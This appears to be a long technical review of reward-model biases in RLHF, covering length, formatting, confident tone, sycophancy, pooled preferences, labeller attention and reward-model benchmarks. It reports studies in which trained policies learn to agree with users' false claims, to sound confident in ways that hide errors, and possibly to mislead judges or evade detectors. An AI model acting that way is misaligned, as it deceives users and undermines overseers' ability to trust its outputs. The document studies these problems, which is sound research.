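The fifth row comes from policies trained without a learned reward model. Their reward depended only on how close an output came to a target length, such as 156 tokens, with the usual KL penalty. They did about as well as policies trained on a reward model. AI judges decided the wins, and they may themselves be biased toward long answers.

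But the judges responded to more than length. Picking the longest of eight samples gave longer outputs than training with the length reward did on WebGPT and RLCD, but won much less often. So training for length must also have changed what the policy wrote. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty ruled out easy ways to fill space, such as repetition, and pushed the policy towards fuller descriptions. Without the penalty, the length-trained policies won only 53% and 51% of comparisons on these two datasets.

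The researchers also tracked the reward gap on each training pair. Most gaps stayed near zero, so the model learned little from most of the data. When the model was confident, it usually favored the longer answer, whether it was right or wrong. A small set of easy pairs may therefore teach the model to rely on length before it learns anything harder.

### Lists and confident tone

Reward models can favour formatting because people do. In Bharadwaj and colleagues' test, the reward models scored the version with a list higher 89.5% of the time, but disagreed with people on only about 15% of pairs. Votes on LMArena also favour lists and bold text. If a designer considers this a bias, training a reward model to predict people's choices more accurately won't fix it, because people share the preference.

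A confident tone is more dangerous than a list because it can keep people from noticing errors. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) told language models either to answer "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively" or to be cautious and uncertain. Crowdworkers marked the errors in the answers, and the researchers themselves checked a sample of 300 for each type of error.

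The crowdworkers missed factual errors, especially when the answer sounded confident. They reported more factual errors in the cautious answers than in ordinary ones, while the researchers found fewer. The cautious answers tended to be shorter, so they made fewer claims that could be wrong.

A separate experiment showed a related problem with overall ratings. One group rated answers from 1 to 5, and another marked ten kinds of error. Refusing to answer lowered the rating most, and factual errors lowered it much less. Ratings also rose with assertiveness (a correlation of 0.68), although good answers may sound more assertive.

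The evidence that training on such ratings makes models more assertive is weaker. Llama 2, which Meta trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than other models whose answers people rated equally good. But the models differed in many other ways.

### Agreeing with the user

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested whether the human labels themselves favor flattery. They had GPT-4 describe 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's helpfulness data using 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful or better matched the user's beliefs. They then estimated how each feature affected the workers' choices, holding the others constant. No feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's views was consistently among the most predictive features, but truthfulness also made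 an answer more likely to be chosen.

The researchers then tested the reward model behind Anthropic's Claude 2 on 266 common misconceptions. It scored a persuasive answer endorsing the misconception above a brief correction 95% of the time. Part of this must be a bias toward detail, because the reward model usually scored a correction that explained the mistake above the answer endorsing it. On the hardest misconceptions, though, it still scored the false answer higher 45% of the time. People who couldn't look anything up also usually preferred the explained correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder. The test was severe because the researchers had picked each false answer as the one a related reward model scored highest out of 4,096.

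Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Preference Data to Personalization* that agreeing with the user is often right. They used an AI judge to assess how strongly each answer agreed with the user and whether the user's claim was valid. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often the more agreeable answer was preferred than the less agreeable one.

| Kind of claim | Anthropic's HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
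|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Invalid claims about morals or relationships | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Community Alignment is a dataset of choices by people in five countries, designed to capture differences in values. Its labellers hardly favoured agreement, so the bias towards agreement isn't universal. But even when labellers reward agreement for good reasons, because most of the users' claims in a dataset are valid, a reward model may learn that agreement is good without learning to check the claims.

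### When training amplifies agreement

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when optimising against a reward makes a policy agree more with false claims. The best policy weights each output's starting probability by exp(r/β), as shown earlier. If the starting model agrees with a false claim a share p of the time, the trained policy agrees a share

p × M₁ / [p × M₁ + (1 − p) × M₀]

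of the time, where M₁ is the average of exp(r/β) over agreeing answers and M₀ is the average over correcting ones. So agreement rises when M₁ is greater than M₀ and falls when it is smaller.

Suppose the starting model agrees 20% of the time, every agreeing answer scores 1 point above every correcting one, and β is 0.5. Then M₁ is e² (about 7.4) times M₀, and training raises agreement to 65%. If the correcting answers score 1 point higher instead, agreement falls to about 3%. The result also depends on the starting model. If it agreed 1% of the time, the same 1-point advantage for agreeing answers would raise agreement to only about 7%.

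Labellers can prefer agreement in most pairs even if the resulting reward doesn't favour it on average. For example, if agreeing answers win 60% of the time in nine kinds of pair but 1% of the time in a tenth, the average log-odds across the ten kinds are slightly negative (−0.09), because the strong preference against agreement in the tenth kind outweighs the mild preference for it in the other nine.

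Shapira and colleagues collected 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each of many questions in which the user suggested something false. Public reward models scored the agreeing answers higher on average for roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. As n grew, best-of-n sampling made agreement more common on those questions and less common on the rest.

This helps explain why Sharma and colleagues found mixed effects. Best-of-n sampling with the Claude 2 reward model made answers less likely to repeat users' mistakes. During reinforcement learning, however, the policy became more likely to repeat those mistakes and to adjust its feedback to users' opinions. Some sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning, so the reward model wasn't the only cause.

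Shapira and colleagues also suspect, but didn't test, that labels are more biased when people judge answers to their own prompts, since those people may believe the mistake in the prompt. Bhattacharjee and colleagues' figures give this mixed support. Arena voters and the workers who produced Anthropic's data both wrote their own prompts, but Arena voters often favoured agreement with invalid moral claims, while the workers favoured it much less.

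AI judges can add the same bias towards sycophancy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues picked 20 desirable values because judges applying them tended to favour sycophantic answers, then had a language model write marking criteria for them. The criteria for "social harmony" included an instruction to "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". After 1,000 training steps, a small Llama model agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time when the criteria emphasised a value and 36.9% when they emphasised its opposite. The gap grew throughout training but remained modest, even though the researchers had chosen the values to produce one.

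### Changing the labels

Developers can try to prevent a bias by changing the task or the instructions. Stiennon's team used only posts whose human-written summaries had 24 to 48 tokens, which limited the effect length could have. For other biases, Hosking and colleagues suggest precise instructions, several examples and trained labellers. But instructions have limits, since Hosking's crowdworkers were asked directly about factual errors and still missed those in confident answers. Labellers who don't know the subject need time and sources as well as a warning about tone.

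Another option is to balance the data. Singhal and colleagues removed pairs until the longer answer won as often as the shorter one at each difference in length. They also tried keeping all the pairs and adding new ones that ranked an answer to the question asked above a good answer to a different question, even if the first answer had lost its original comparison. The table gives each reward model's accuracy on pairs not used in training and, after the slash, the correlation between its scores and length.

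| Training data | WebGPT | Stack Exchange | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original pairs | 61.5% / 0.72 | 70.0% / 0.55 | 80.0% / 0.67 |
| Balanced by length | 52.6% / −0.13 | 61.9% / −0.09 | 73.1% / 0.62 |
| Added mismatched answers | 62.5% / 0.35 | 72.6% / 0.37 | 80.0% / 0.43 |

Balancing lowered accuracy by 7 to 9 points. This overstates the harm, because longer answers also win more often in the test pairs, so a model that ignores length loses a shortcut that works on the test. Comparing the policies is fairer. On Stack Exchange, the policy trained with balanced data wrote 148 tokens on average instead of 257, and AI judges preferred it to the ordinary one 57% of the time. On RLCD, where balancing had barely reduced the correlation, they preferred the balanced policy only 44% of the time. The mismatched answers kept the reward models accurate, but the resulting policies won 58% of the time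 on Stack Exchange and only 44% on RLCD.

Developers can also edit pairs to target a particular bias. Bharadwaj and colleagues took training pairs in which neither answer had a given feature, and had GPT-4o add it to the losing answer. They then continued training the reward models on these pairs, mixed with ordinary ones from Chatbot Arena. Average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and scores on RewardBench hardly changed.

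Nearly all the improvement came from vagueness, where disagreement fell by 22.8 points, and jargon, where it fell by 17.1. Disagreement over length fell by only 3.4 points, and it rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery. The reward models had not favoured lists or flattery more than people did, so the edited pairs overcorrected. In those pairs the feature appears only in losing answers, so the reward model can learn that lists, for example, are bad rather than irrelevant. Adding the feature to the winner in half of the edited pairs might avoid this.

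These methods work only for biases that someone has already thought of. *RewardExplainer* (2026) looks for others by having a model generate explanations of a reward model's preferences. The researchers keep explanations that point to features seemingly unrelated to quality, add each of these features to losing answers, and retrain the reward model. Because the features are added only to losing answers, overcorrection is a risk here too.

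### Changing the score

A length penalty subtracts from an answer's score for each character, without changing the reward model. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) uses a penalty of 0.001 per character as a simple baseline, so 500 extra characters lower the score by half a point whether they contain padding or a necessary warning. The paper's proposed method is more selective. It searches the reward model for neurons linked to each of five biases and changes their activity while the model scores an answer.

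Penalties can also disrupt training. When Singhal and colleagues penalised length during reinforcement learning, the policy's reward did not rise on two of the three datasets. On the third, average length fell from 94 tokens to 72, but AI judges preferred the penalised policy to the ordinary one only 44% of the time.

To reduce sycophancy, Shapira and colleagues derive a penalty that applies only when a policy agrees with a false claim. It is just large enough to stop training from increasing such agreement, and it otherwise changes the policy as little as possible. They haven't tested it, though they cite earlier work in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy under best-of-n sampling. The penalty needs a program that detects agreement with false claims, and a policy may learn to agree in ways the program misses.

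Before each conversation scored by the Claude 2 reward model, Sharma and colleagues inserted a user message asking for truthful answers. Best-of-n sampling then produced less sycophantic answers than it did without the message. So the reward model could detect some of the false answers it had been rewarding.

Developers can also ask labellers to score accuracy, relevance and other qualities separately, and then choose the weights themselves. But a labeller's general impression of an answer can influence every score. Hosking and colleagues showed crowdworkers some answers that belonged to a different question. The crowdworkers correctly marked these as irrelevant, but they also reported more factual errors and self-contradictions in them, even though neither depends on the question. Duan and colleagues' method is meant to separate such qualities inside the reward model, using features that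 can only add to the score. Nobody specifies these features in advance, so the method doesn't need separate labels, but the model isn't guaranteed to discard length and keep accuracy.

### Estimating style and content together

When developers want to rank language models, they can estimate the effect of style from the votes and remove it. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang introduced this correction for Chatbot Arena in 2024. It adds style terms to the Bradley–Terry formula:

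P(A wins) = σ(θ_A − θ_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄)

Here θ_A and θ_B are the strengths of the two language models, and z₁ to z₄ are the differences between their answers in length, headings, lists and bold text. Each is a relative difference, (a − b)/(a + b), where a and b are the amounts in the two answers. The organisers then put the four differences on a common scale. The regression estimates the strengths θ and the style effects γ from the same votes, and the corrected ranking uses only the strengths.

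Suppose model A writes 300 words where model B writes 100, and A wins 62% of the votes. The difference in length divided by the total length is 200/400, or 0.5. If the regression over all votes gives length a coefficient of 1, length alone predicts a win rate of σ(0.5), which is also 62%. The regression would then rate the two models as equally strong.

In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues used a simpler version whose only style term was the logarithm of the ratio of the two summaries' lengths. Adjusting for length lowered the rate at which people preferred their 6.7-billion-parameter policy's summaries to human-written ones by about 5 points, to about 65%. Length explained about a third of that policy's advantage over a model of the same size that only imitated human summaries.

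Developers could treat a reward model the same way, by including the style terms in training and leaving them out when scoring. But the regression corrects only for the features it includes, so flattery and a confident tone would still count as content. It can also remove too much. If one answer is longer because it includes a step the other left out, some of the credit for that step goes to length.

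### When longer answers are better

Length can be hard to separate from quality in news summaries. Stiennon's labellers gave the first three sentences of an article an average score of 6.23 out of 7, and the official highlights 5.54, but the three sentences were about 50% longer. A regression predicted that they would score only 5.68 at equal length, so length accounted for most of the difference. The longer summaries scored higher partly because they covered more of the article, which is an advantage for a reader who wants the whole story but not for someone skimming headlines.

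Other features that look like biases can also be useful. Hosking and colleagues' own checks found fewer factual errors in answers written in complex language, so penalising complexity could have made the answers less accurate. A reward model that penalised all agreement with users would train a policy to dispute their correct statements.

Before correcting a reward model's bias toward length, developers can make two longer versions of the same answer, one with redundant phrases and one with a fact that the original lacked. A good correction should stop the model from scoring the redundant version above the original, but still let it score the version with the added fact higher.

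## When one score cannot represent the judgements

Even if developers removed every bias towards length or flattery and could buy unlimited comparisons, the reward model would still have to give each output a single number. That number can mislead because people want different things, and because they overlook differences between outputs that would have changed their choice.

### What pooling people does to the reward

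A reward model's input usually includes the prompt and the outputs, but not who chose between them. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call such unrecorded influences "hidden context" and work out how they affect training. If people compare every pair of outputs equally often, the fitted reward ranks the outputs by Borda count, a voting rule that here scores each output by its average chance of beating the others.

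Their example is a chatbot that helps school students apply to college. Most of its users come from richer families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students in the United States. The values below are made up for illustration.

| Users | Share | Value of an answer that mentions the grant | Value of an answer that leaves it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher-income | 80% | 0 | 1 |
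| Low-income | 20% | 10 | 0 |
| Average | | 2.0 | 0.8 |

Mentioning the grant is better on average. But if everyone picks the answer they value more, leaving it out wins 80% of the comparisons, and its reward is log(0.8/0.2), or 1.39 points, higher. The low-income students' strong objection has no more effect than a mild one, because each of them makes only one choice. People may choose less consistently when they care less, which helps the minority a little, but if each person followed the Bradley–Terry model, leaving out the grant would still win 58% of the time.

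Pooling does not always cause this problem. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the reward still ranks outputs by their average value if people's departures from that average are independent and follow the same distribution for every output. The ranking can go wrong when some outputs divide people more than others. They warn that the average is not always a better guide, because catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. The Borda count also gives labellers a reason to misreport their preferences, for example by voting against an output they like because it is the main rival of their favourite.

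*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) uses two equally large groups and three outputs to illustrate another odd property of the Borda count.

| Output | Value to group 1 | Value to group 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 6 | 3 | 4.5 |
| Y | 1 | 9 | 5.0 |
| Z | 4 | 4 | 4.0 |

People prefer Y to X 50.2% of the time, but they prefer X to Z 57% of the time and Y to Z only 52% of the time. Comparisons with Z therefore raise X's score more than Y's. Y ranks first when Z makes up 2% of the outputs in the data, and X ranks first when Z makes up 4%, even though people's preferences are the same in both cases.

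In another of their examples, one group strongly prefers long summaries, another strongly prefers short ones, and a third slightly prefers medium ones. Short and long summaries have the highest average value, but medium ones win 50.3% of comparisons against each and rank first. The reward gap is tiny, so it would barely change a policy under a normal KL penalty. It would matter more if developers picked the output with the highest score.

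### Who disagrees about what

Researchers need to know who made each judgement to study these differences, so Kirk and colleagues built the PRISM dataset (2024) to record it. About 1,500 people from 75 countries answered questions about themselves, then held roughly 8,000 conversations with 21 language models and scored the replies from 1 to 100. Some conversations could be on any topic, while others were about values or controversial subjects.

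People differed in what they talked about as well as in what they liked. For example, older participants were more likely than younger ones to bring up elections and travel. A gap between two groups' average scores can therefore come partly from differences in their prompts. To isolate a difference in taste, researchers need both groups to judge the same replies.

Opinion polls put the same question to everyone. Shirali and colleagues used a Pew survey in which 5,101 Americans said how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. They treated the four possible answers, from "very likely" to "not at all likely", as outputs and estimated how much Republicans, Democrats and everyone else valued each. The third answer had the highest Borda count, although every group ranked it second or third. The fourth had the highest average value. Changing how often each answer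 appeared in comparisons also changed the Borda winner. They selected this question from many, so the result shows that such reversals can happen with real opinions but not how common they are.

### What pairs of outputs cannot reveal

Developers often can't recover the groups from anonymous choices between two outputs. For example, two populations might each be divided into equal halves that rank three outputs differently.

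| | First half's ranking | Second half's ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Population 1 | D, E, F | F, E, D |
| Population 2 | E, D, F | F, D, E |

In both populations, voters split 50–50 on every pair of outputs, but the natural compromise is E in the first population and D in the second. A developer cannot tell from anonymous pairwise votes, however many there are, which population cast them.

According to *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), Chidambaram and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about direct preference optimisation, finding that two-way choices can mix up the preferences of different groups so that they cannot be separated without extra information or assumptions. Raheja and Pochhi report that identifying hidden types of labeller requires rankings of at least three outputs. In the example, asking for the best of three would be enough, because nobody in the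 first population would choose E and nobody in the second would choose D. The InstructGPT team collected rankings of three or more outputs, but its loss used them only as separate pairs.

Even a 50–50 vote on a single pair can have several causes. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) shows that developers can distinguish these causes by combining the repeated labels mentioned earlier with an option not to choose.

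| Cause of the 50–50 vote | Two people disagree | One person gives different answers on two occasions | People decline to choose, if allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone answers at random | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Two equal groups firmly disagree | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Everyone sees a tie but has to choose | 50% | 50% | 100% |

In a real dataset, disagreement will have a mix of causes. The difference between the first two percentages in each row then measures how much of the disagreement is lasting.

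Saravanan and colleagues tested this only on simulated data, with 512 ordinary labels for each comparison, whereas many real datasets have one. A developer could more easily estimate the average lasting disagreement across a sample of comparisons. The method also assumes that a person's second answer doesn't depend on remembering the first. If people repeat themselves to seem consistent, random choices will look like firm opinions.

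### When people miss the difference

Asking twice doesn't help with a labeller who overlooks the same mistake both times. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, describes such choices with the formula

log-odds of choosing the first output = η + βΔ

Here Δ is how much better the first output would seem to someone who had checked everything relevant. The multiplier β is how much of Δ people notice, and η is any tendency unrelated to Δ, such as choosing whichever output comes first.

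Suppose η is 0. If Δ is 0.2 and people notice all of it (β = 1), the log-odds are 0.2 and the better output wins 55% of the time. The result is the same if Δ is 4 but people notice only a twentieth of it (β = 0.05), as in the earlier example of a long proof with a hidden mistake. A reward model trained on the votes would give both pairs the same small gap, even though the outputs are nearly equal in the first pair and very different in the second.

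With more votes, we could measure the 55% more precisely, but we would still learn only the product of β and Δ. Even finding out which output is better takes many labels when β is small. Xing proves that a test with at most a 5% chance of error needs at least 3.24/(βΔ)² labels. For a difference of one point, that is 324 labels when β is 0.1 and 1,296 when β is 0.05, and no number is enough when β is 0.

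### Three correct majorities and a wrong ranking

Uneven attention, like the random reversals discussed earlier, can produce a wrong ranking even when the majority is right about every pair. In Xing's example, three outputs have true values A = 2, B = 1 and C = 0. People easily notice C's flaws when they compare it with B, but A's advantages are harder to see. The small number e sets the overall strength of the votes.

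| Comparison | True difference | Attention (β) | Observed log-odds | Votes for the better output if e = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 1 | e | e | 60% |
| A over C | 2 | e/2 | e | 60% |
| B over C | 1 | 5e | 5e | 88% |

To fit scores, set C to 0 and call the other two scores a and b. When e is small and people see each pair equally often, Bradley–Terry training gives nearly the same result as least squares, which minimises

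(a − b − e)² + (a − e)² + (b − 5e)²

Setting the derivatives with respect to a and b to zero gives two equations:

2a − b = 2e

2b − a = 4e

The solution is a = 8e/3 and b = 10e/3, so B ranks first. With e = 0.4, an exact Bradley–Terry fit gives A a score of 0.98 and B 1.11. It predicts that people will choose A over B 47% of the time, but they do so 60% of the time.

B leads because it beats C so often. It wins 40% of its comparisons with A and 88% of those with C, an average of 64%, while A wins 60% of its comparisons with each of the other two. This is the Borda count again, but with differences in attention instead of differences between people.

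### Testing for cycles

Adding up the log-odds around each loop of comparisons shows whether any set of scores can reproduce the votes exactly. If such scores exist, each total must be zero, because each output's score is added once and subtracted once. In the example, going from A to B to C and back to A gives e + 5e − e = 5e, so no scores fit.

Scores can pass this test and still be wrong. If everyone gave an extra point to a familiar format, the log-odds would still add up to zero around every loop, and the reward would include that point. Most preference datasets have only two outputs per prompt, so they contain no loops to test.

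Votes on LMArena do contain loops when the items compared are language models rather than single outputs. Xing started with 57,477 votes, dropped the ties and kept pairs of models with at least 100 remaining votes, which left 15,001 votes on 74 pairs. About 4.2% of the variation in the log-odds was cyclic, so no set of scores could reproduce it. In simulated votes that followed the Bradley–Terry model exactly, chance produced an average of 2.5%, and a share as large as 4.2% was rare (p = 0.008).

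The mismatch is probably real, but it is small. After allowing for chance, using scores instead of the true choice rates loses only about 0.0013 bits of information per vote. The result depends on how Xing treated ties, which made up 31% of the original votes. Counting each tie as half a win for each model weakened the evidence for a mismatch to p = 0.06.

The cause of the excess cycles is less clear. Xing points out that pooling different people and prompts can also produce cycles. The excess was largest for programming, where answers can be hard to check, but this could be due to chance (p = 0.088). Mathematics had no excess, even though mistakes there are also easy to miss, which is weak evidence against attention as the explanation.

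### The choice of pairs

When no set of scores fits all the votes, training can only find an approximate fit. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove that minimizing the Bradley–Terry loss gives the scores whose predicted choice rates are closest to the real ones, with each pair weighted by how often it appears in the data. These weights affect which scores are learned unless some set of scores fits perfectly and there is enough data to find it.

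In Xing's example, suppose people compare A with B three times as often as they compare either of the other pairs. Least squares then gives A a score of 22e/7 and B a score of 20e/7, so A ranks first even though people vote exactly as before. A developer who knew that A and B were the main rivals could therefore improve the ranking by collecting more comparisons between them, but developers usually don't know this in advance for new outputs.

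### Separate rewards for groups or people

If the problem comes from pooling different people's judgements, developers can train a separate reward for each group or person. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) does this by inferring a hidden variable for each user and making the reward depend on it. In the college example, the chatbot could then mention the grant to students who need it.

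This requires several choices from each person, or some record of which group they belong to. Shirali and colleagues derived an approximate correction to direct preference optimisation that needs only pairs of comparisons made by the same person. Even when every group had labelled every comparison, they found that direct preference optimisation could reliably reach the best shared policy only by discarding the comparisons on which groups disagreed. They prove that no loss of this kind can use those comparisons and still reliably reach that policy. Training separate reward models avoids the problem but requires more resources.

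A developer who wants one policy for everyone still has to combine the groups' rewards. The seemingly fair rule of maximising the worst-off group's reward depends on where zero is on each group's scale, which comparisons don't determine. Suppose one group scores two outputs 3 and 1, and another scores them 0 and 1. The lowest score is 0 for the first output and 1 for the second, so the second wins. Adding 5 to both of the second group's scores changes none of its choices, but the lowest scores become 3 and 1, so the first output wins.

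If outputs are ranked by their average reward across groups, adding a constant to one group's scores doesn't change the ranking, because it raises every output's average equally. But the ranking does depend on how far apart each group's scores for different outputs are. Under the Bradley–Terry model, those gaps measure how consistently people choose, so a group that chooses consistently but cares little can outweigh one that cares more but finds the choice harder.

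*Pareto-Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context* (2024) treats the groups' preferences as separate goals instead of choosing weights for them at first. It looks for policies that can't be made better for one group without becoming worse for another. There can be many such policies, and someone still has to choose one.

### A range of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed predicting a distribution of scores for each output. In one version, the reward model gives every output a mean m and a standard deviation s, and the chance that the first of two outputs wins is

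Φ[(m₁ − m₂) / √(s₁² + s₂²)]

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which plays the same role as the logistic function. The other version predicts a probability for each of several fixed score levels. A wide distribution suggests that people disagree about the output, or that they judge it by different standards.

The researchers tested both versions on Anthropic's data, in which some labels reward helpfulness and others harmlessness, but hid which labels were which. They then measured how often each reward model scored a harmful answer higher than a safe one on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. In the "cautious" rows, each answer is scored near the bottom of its distribution, at the value it should exceed 99% of the time.

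| Reward model | Labels used | Preferred the harmful answer | Agreed with helpfulness labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Ordinary | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Ordinary | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and standard deviation | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and standard deviation, cautious | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Fixed score levels | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
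| Fixed score levels, cautious | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Predicting distributions helped only when combined with the cautious score. Caution works here because a helpful answer to a dangerous request scores well on helpfulness but badly on harmlessness. It could do harm elsewhere. People also rate information about the Pell Grant differently, so a cautious score might penalise that information further.

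Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* that comparisons alone also can't determine the scale of the means or standard deviations, because doubling all of them leaves every predicted choice unchanged. They fix this by also labelling each answer as bad, normal or good. Suppose the boundaries between these labels are at 0 and 1. An answer with an 84% chance of being at least normal and a 50% chance of being good must then have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1.

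Fang and colleagues trained a small Llama model on MultiPref, a dataset in which several people judge each comparison. It scored 71.7% on RewardBench with ordinary training, 73.2% with a mean and standard deviation in place of a single score, and 78.4% to 82.1% with the extra labels. But those labels came from an existing reward model or an AI judge, so some of the gain may reflect what these models had already learned about good answers. On PPE-P, a test of human preferences, one version with the extra labels scored 58.2%, slightly below the 59.3% from ordinary training.

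### Response times

People tend to choose faster when they have a strong preference, so response times might show how much each labeller cares. Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, use a standard model from psychology in which a person decides once evidence builds up to a threshold, which happens sooner when the preference is stronger. They prove that choices and response times together can recover a population's average preference, even if every labeller is anonymous and chooses only once.

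In the college example, the low-income students' quick choices would then count for more. But the proof requires everyone to have the same threshold. Without this, a careful person who takes longer over every choice would seem to have weak preferences. The real data in the test also came from choices between rewards available at different times, whereas labellers comparing two long answers spend much of their time reading.

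*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) tries to allow for such differences by comparing response times only within groups of similar comparisons, such as those made by one labeller. It ranks the comparisons in each group from fastest to slowest and trains the reward model to give larger score gaps to the faster ones. With simulated response times, it matched ordinary training with 61% to 83% of the data.

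Real response times did not help on MultiPref. Its labellers also had to rate how strong their preference was and give reasons, which may have obscured the time they took to choose. Using their stated strength of preference added only 0.6 percentage points on RewardBench 2, a test of reward models, and that gain could be chance. The best signal was how many of the four labellers agreed on each comparison, which added 3.0 points. However, using agreement means treating a choice that divides people as a weak preference, so it can't protect a minority with strong views.

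A vision experiment better shows what response times can add. Xing analysed 31,854 choices by 25 people who judged which of two bars was closer to a target angle. A choice gave almost no information about how much closer one bar was than the other (0.0001 bits), while the response time gave a little (0.035 bits). Average response times fell from 2.2 seconds for ties to 1.4 seconds for the largest differences.

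Xing suggests recording response times to separate close comparisons from those with hidden differences. But response times could mislead in the most worrying cases. A labeller who misses a false claim in a polished answer may choose that answer quickly, and the method would then record a strong preference for the wrong one.

### Preferences without scores

Developers can also drop the single score. In Nash learning from human feedback, a model takes two outputs and predicts the probability that people prefer the first. Training then aims to find a policy whose outputs are preferred at least half the time over those of any other policy. If people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, that policy may produce a mix of all three.

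The table applies this method to the earlier examples, leaving out the KL penalty.

| Example | Best by average or true value | Highest fitted score | Nash learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pell Grant | Mention it | Leave it out | Leave it out |
| Outputs X, Y and Z | Y | X or Y, depending on how often Z appears | Y |
| Length of summaries | Short or long | Medium | Medium |
| A, B and C with uneven attention | A | B | A |

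Nash learning corrects the two rankings that depended on which pairs people saw, because it treats each matchup separately. It doesn't help when the majority prefers the worse output, as with the Pell Grant. Xing notes that predicting people's choices accurately, including cycles, doesn't reveal what they would prefer if they noticed everything. Echenique and colleagues cite an analysis in which Nash learning has the best worst-case guarantee, but that guarantee still allows mistakes like these.

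### Helping labellers see more

Every method so far takes the labellers' attention as given. Developers can instead try to raise it with more time, better sources, specialist knowledge or an AI assistant that points out possible errors. In Xing's model, when attention (β) is low, doubling it makes each label about four times as informative, so raising β from 0.05 to 0.2 reduces the number of labels needed by a factor of 16.

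Xing does not test how much any of these measures would raise β and leaves that question to future work. The answer probably depends on the task. Running a program can expose an error that a reader would miss, but consulting a reference book can't settle which of two poems is better. Assistance can also bias the judgements if the assistant points out some kinds of flaw and misses others. Judges need assistance more as policies learn to mislead them.

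### Settling or preserving disagreement

Developers often settle disagreements in the instructions, as the InstructGPT team did when it told labellers whether to put helpfulness or harmlessness first. This makes the labels more consistent, but it also makes the developer responsible for a decision that would otherwise be settled unnoticed by pooling votes. Saravanan and colleagues cite research that traces much of the disagreement in preference data to unclear tasks, answer style and refusals. Clearer instructions can resolve some of this disagreement.

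A shared standard has other advantages. Shirali and colleagues note that a chatbot often has no information about what type of user it is serving, and that a common idea of truth or safety may matter more than individual taste. A personalised reward could also give high scores to answers that confirm a user's mistaken beliefs, if that user likes them.

One argument for preserving disagreement is that whoever writes the instructions may not know what other people need. For example, a developer who had never heard of the Pell Grant could tell labellers to prefer short, general advice. The labellers would then agree that answers should leave the grant out, and their higher agreement would hide the fact that some people need to hear about it. Where people have different tastes, as with the length of a summary, there may also be no reason to give everyone the same answer.

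Saravanan and colleagues suggest a rule based on repeated labels and the option not to choose: average out random disagreement, personalise where disagreement is lasting, and ask for more information where many people decline to choose. They add that lasting disagreement doesn't always deserve to be preserved. Votes on whether a joke is funny and votes on whether a vaccine is safe could show the same lasting split, so developers need to know what the disagreement is about. They can find out by asking labellers for their reasons. If they also keep each person's answer instead of only the majority's, they can reconsider the decision later.

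## Testing a reward model and optimising against it

Training a policy is slow and expensive, so developers first test how well the reward model ranks existing outputs. These tests can't fully predict what happens during training, when the policy drifts towards whatever the reward model scores highest, including kinds of output that nobody has compared.

### Accuracy on unused comparisons

The simplest way to test a reward model is to count how often it gives the higher score to the output people chose, using comparisons kept out of training. Wrong labels limit the accuracy that even a perfect model could reach, so it helps to know how often people agree with each other. Stiennon and colleagues trained reward models on summaries of Reddit posts and tested them on summaries of news articles. Their 6.7-billion-parameter model matched labellers' choices 66.5% of the time, almost as often as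 the labellers matched each other (66.9%).

A reward model's test result depends heavily on which outputs the test compares. When the team swapped the roles of the people in a summary, the same model scored the original above the altered copy 97.2% of the time. But when both summaries came from policies trained on human feedback, the team's reward models agreed with labellers only 62% of the time. Such pairs are hard to judge because both summaries are fairly good. A reward model has to judge outputs like these late in a policy's training.

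### Benchmarks with known answers

Benchmarks test reward models on answers whose quality is already known, often because someone planted a flaw in the worse one. The best reward models score over 90% on the original RewardBench, which leaves little room to tell them apart. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder successor with 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them unpublished requests that people typed into a chatbot. In most of the test, the reward model has to score one good answer above three bad ones, so guessing gives 25% instead of 50%.

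The researchers made the bad answers differently for each skill. For factual questions, they collected natural mistakes and told language models to include subtle errors. For precise instructions, they added a rule such as "Answer without the letter u" and used a program to find answers that broke it. For the "focus" questions, a language model answered a slightly altered version of the prompt, which produced fluent text that did not fit the original prompt.

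The "ties" questions have several right answers. If someone asks for a colour of the rainbow, "red" and "green" should both score well above "brown", and the gap between "red" and "green" should be smaller than the gap between right and wrong answers. A reward model that scored "red" far above the other right answers would train a policy to say "red" every time.

| Model | Average | Facts | Precise instructions | Maths | Safety | Focus | Ties |
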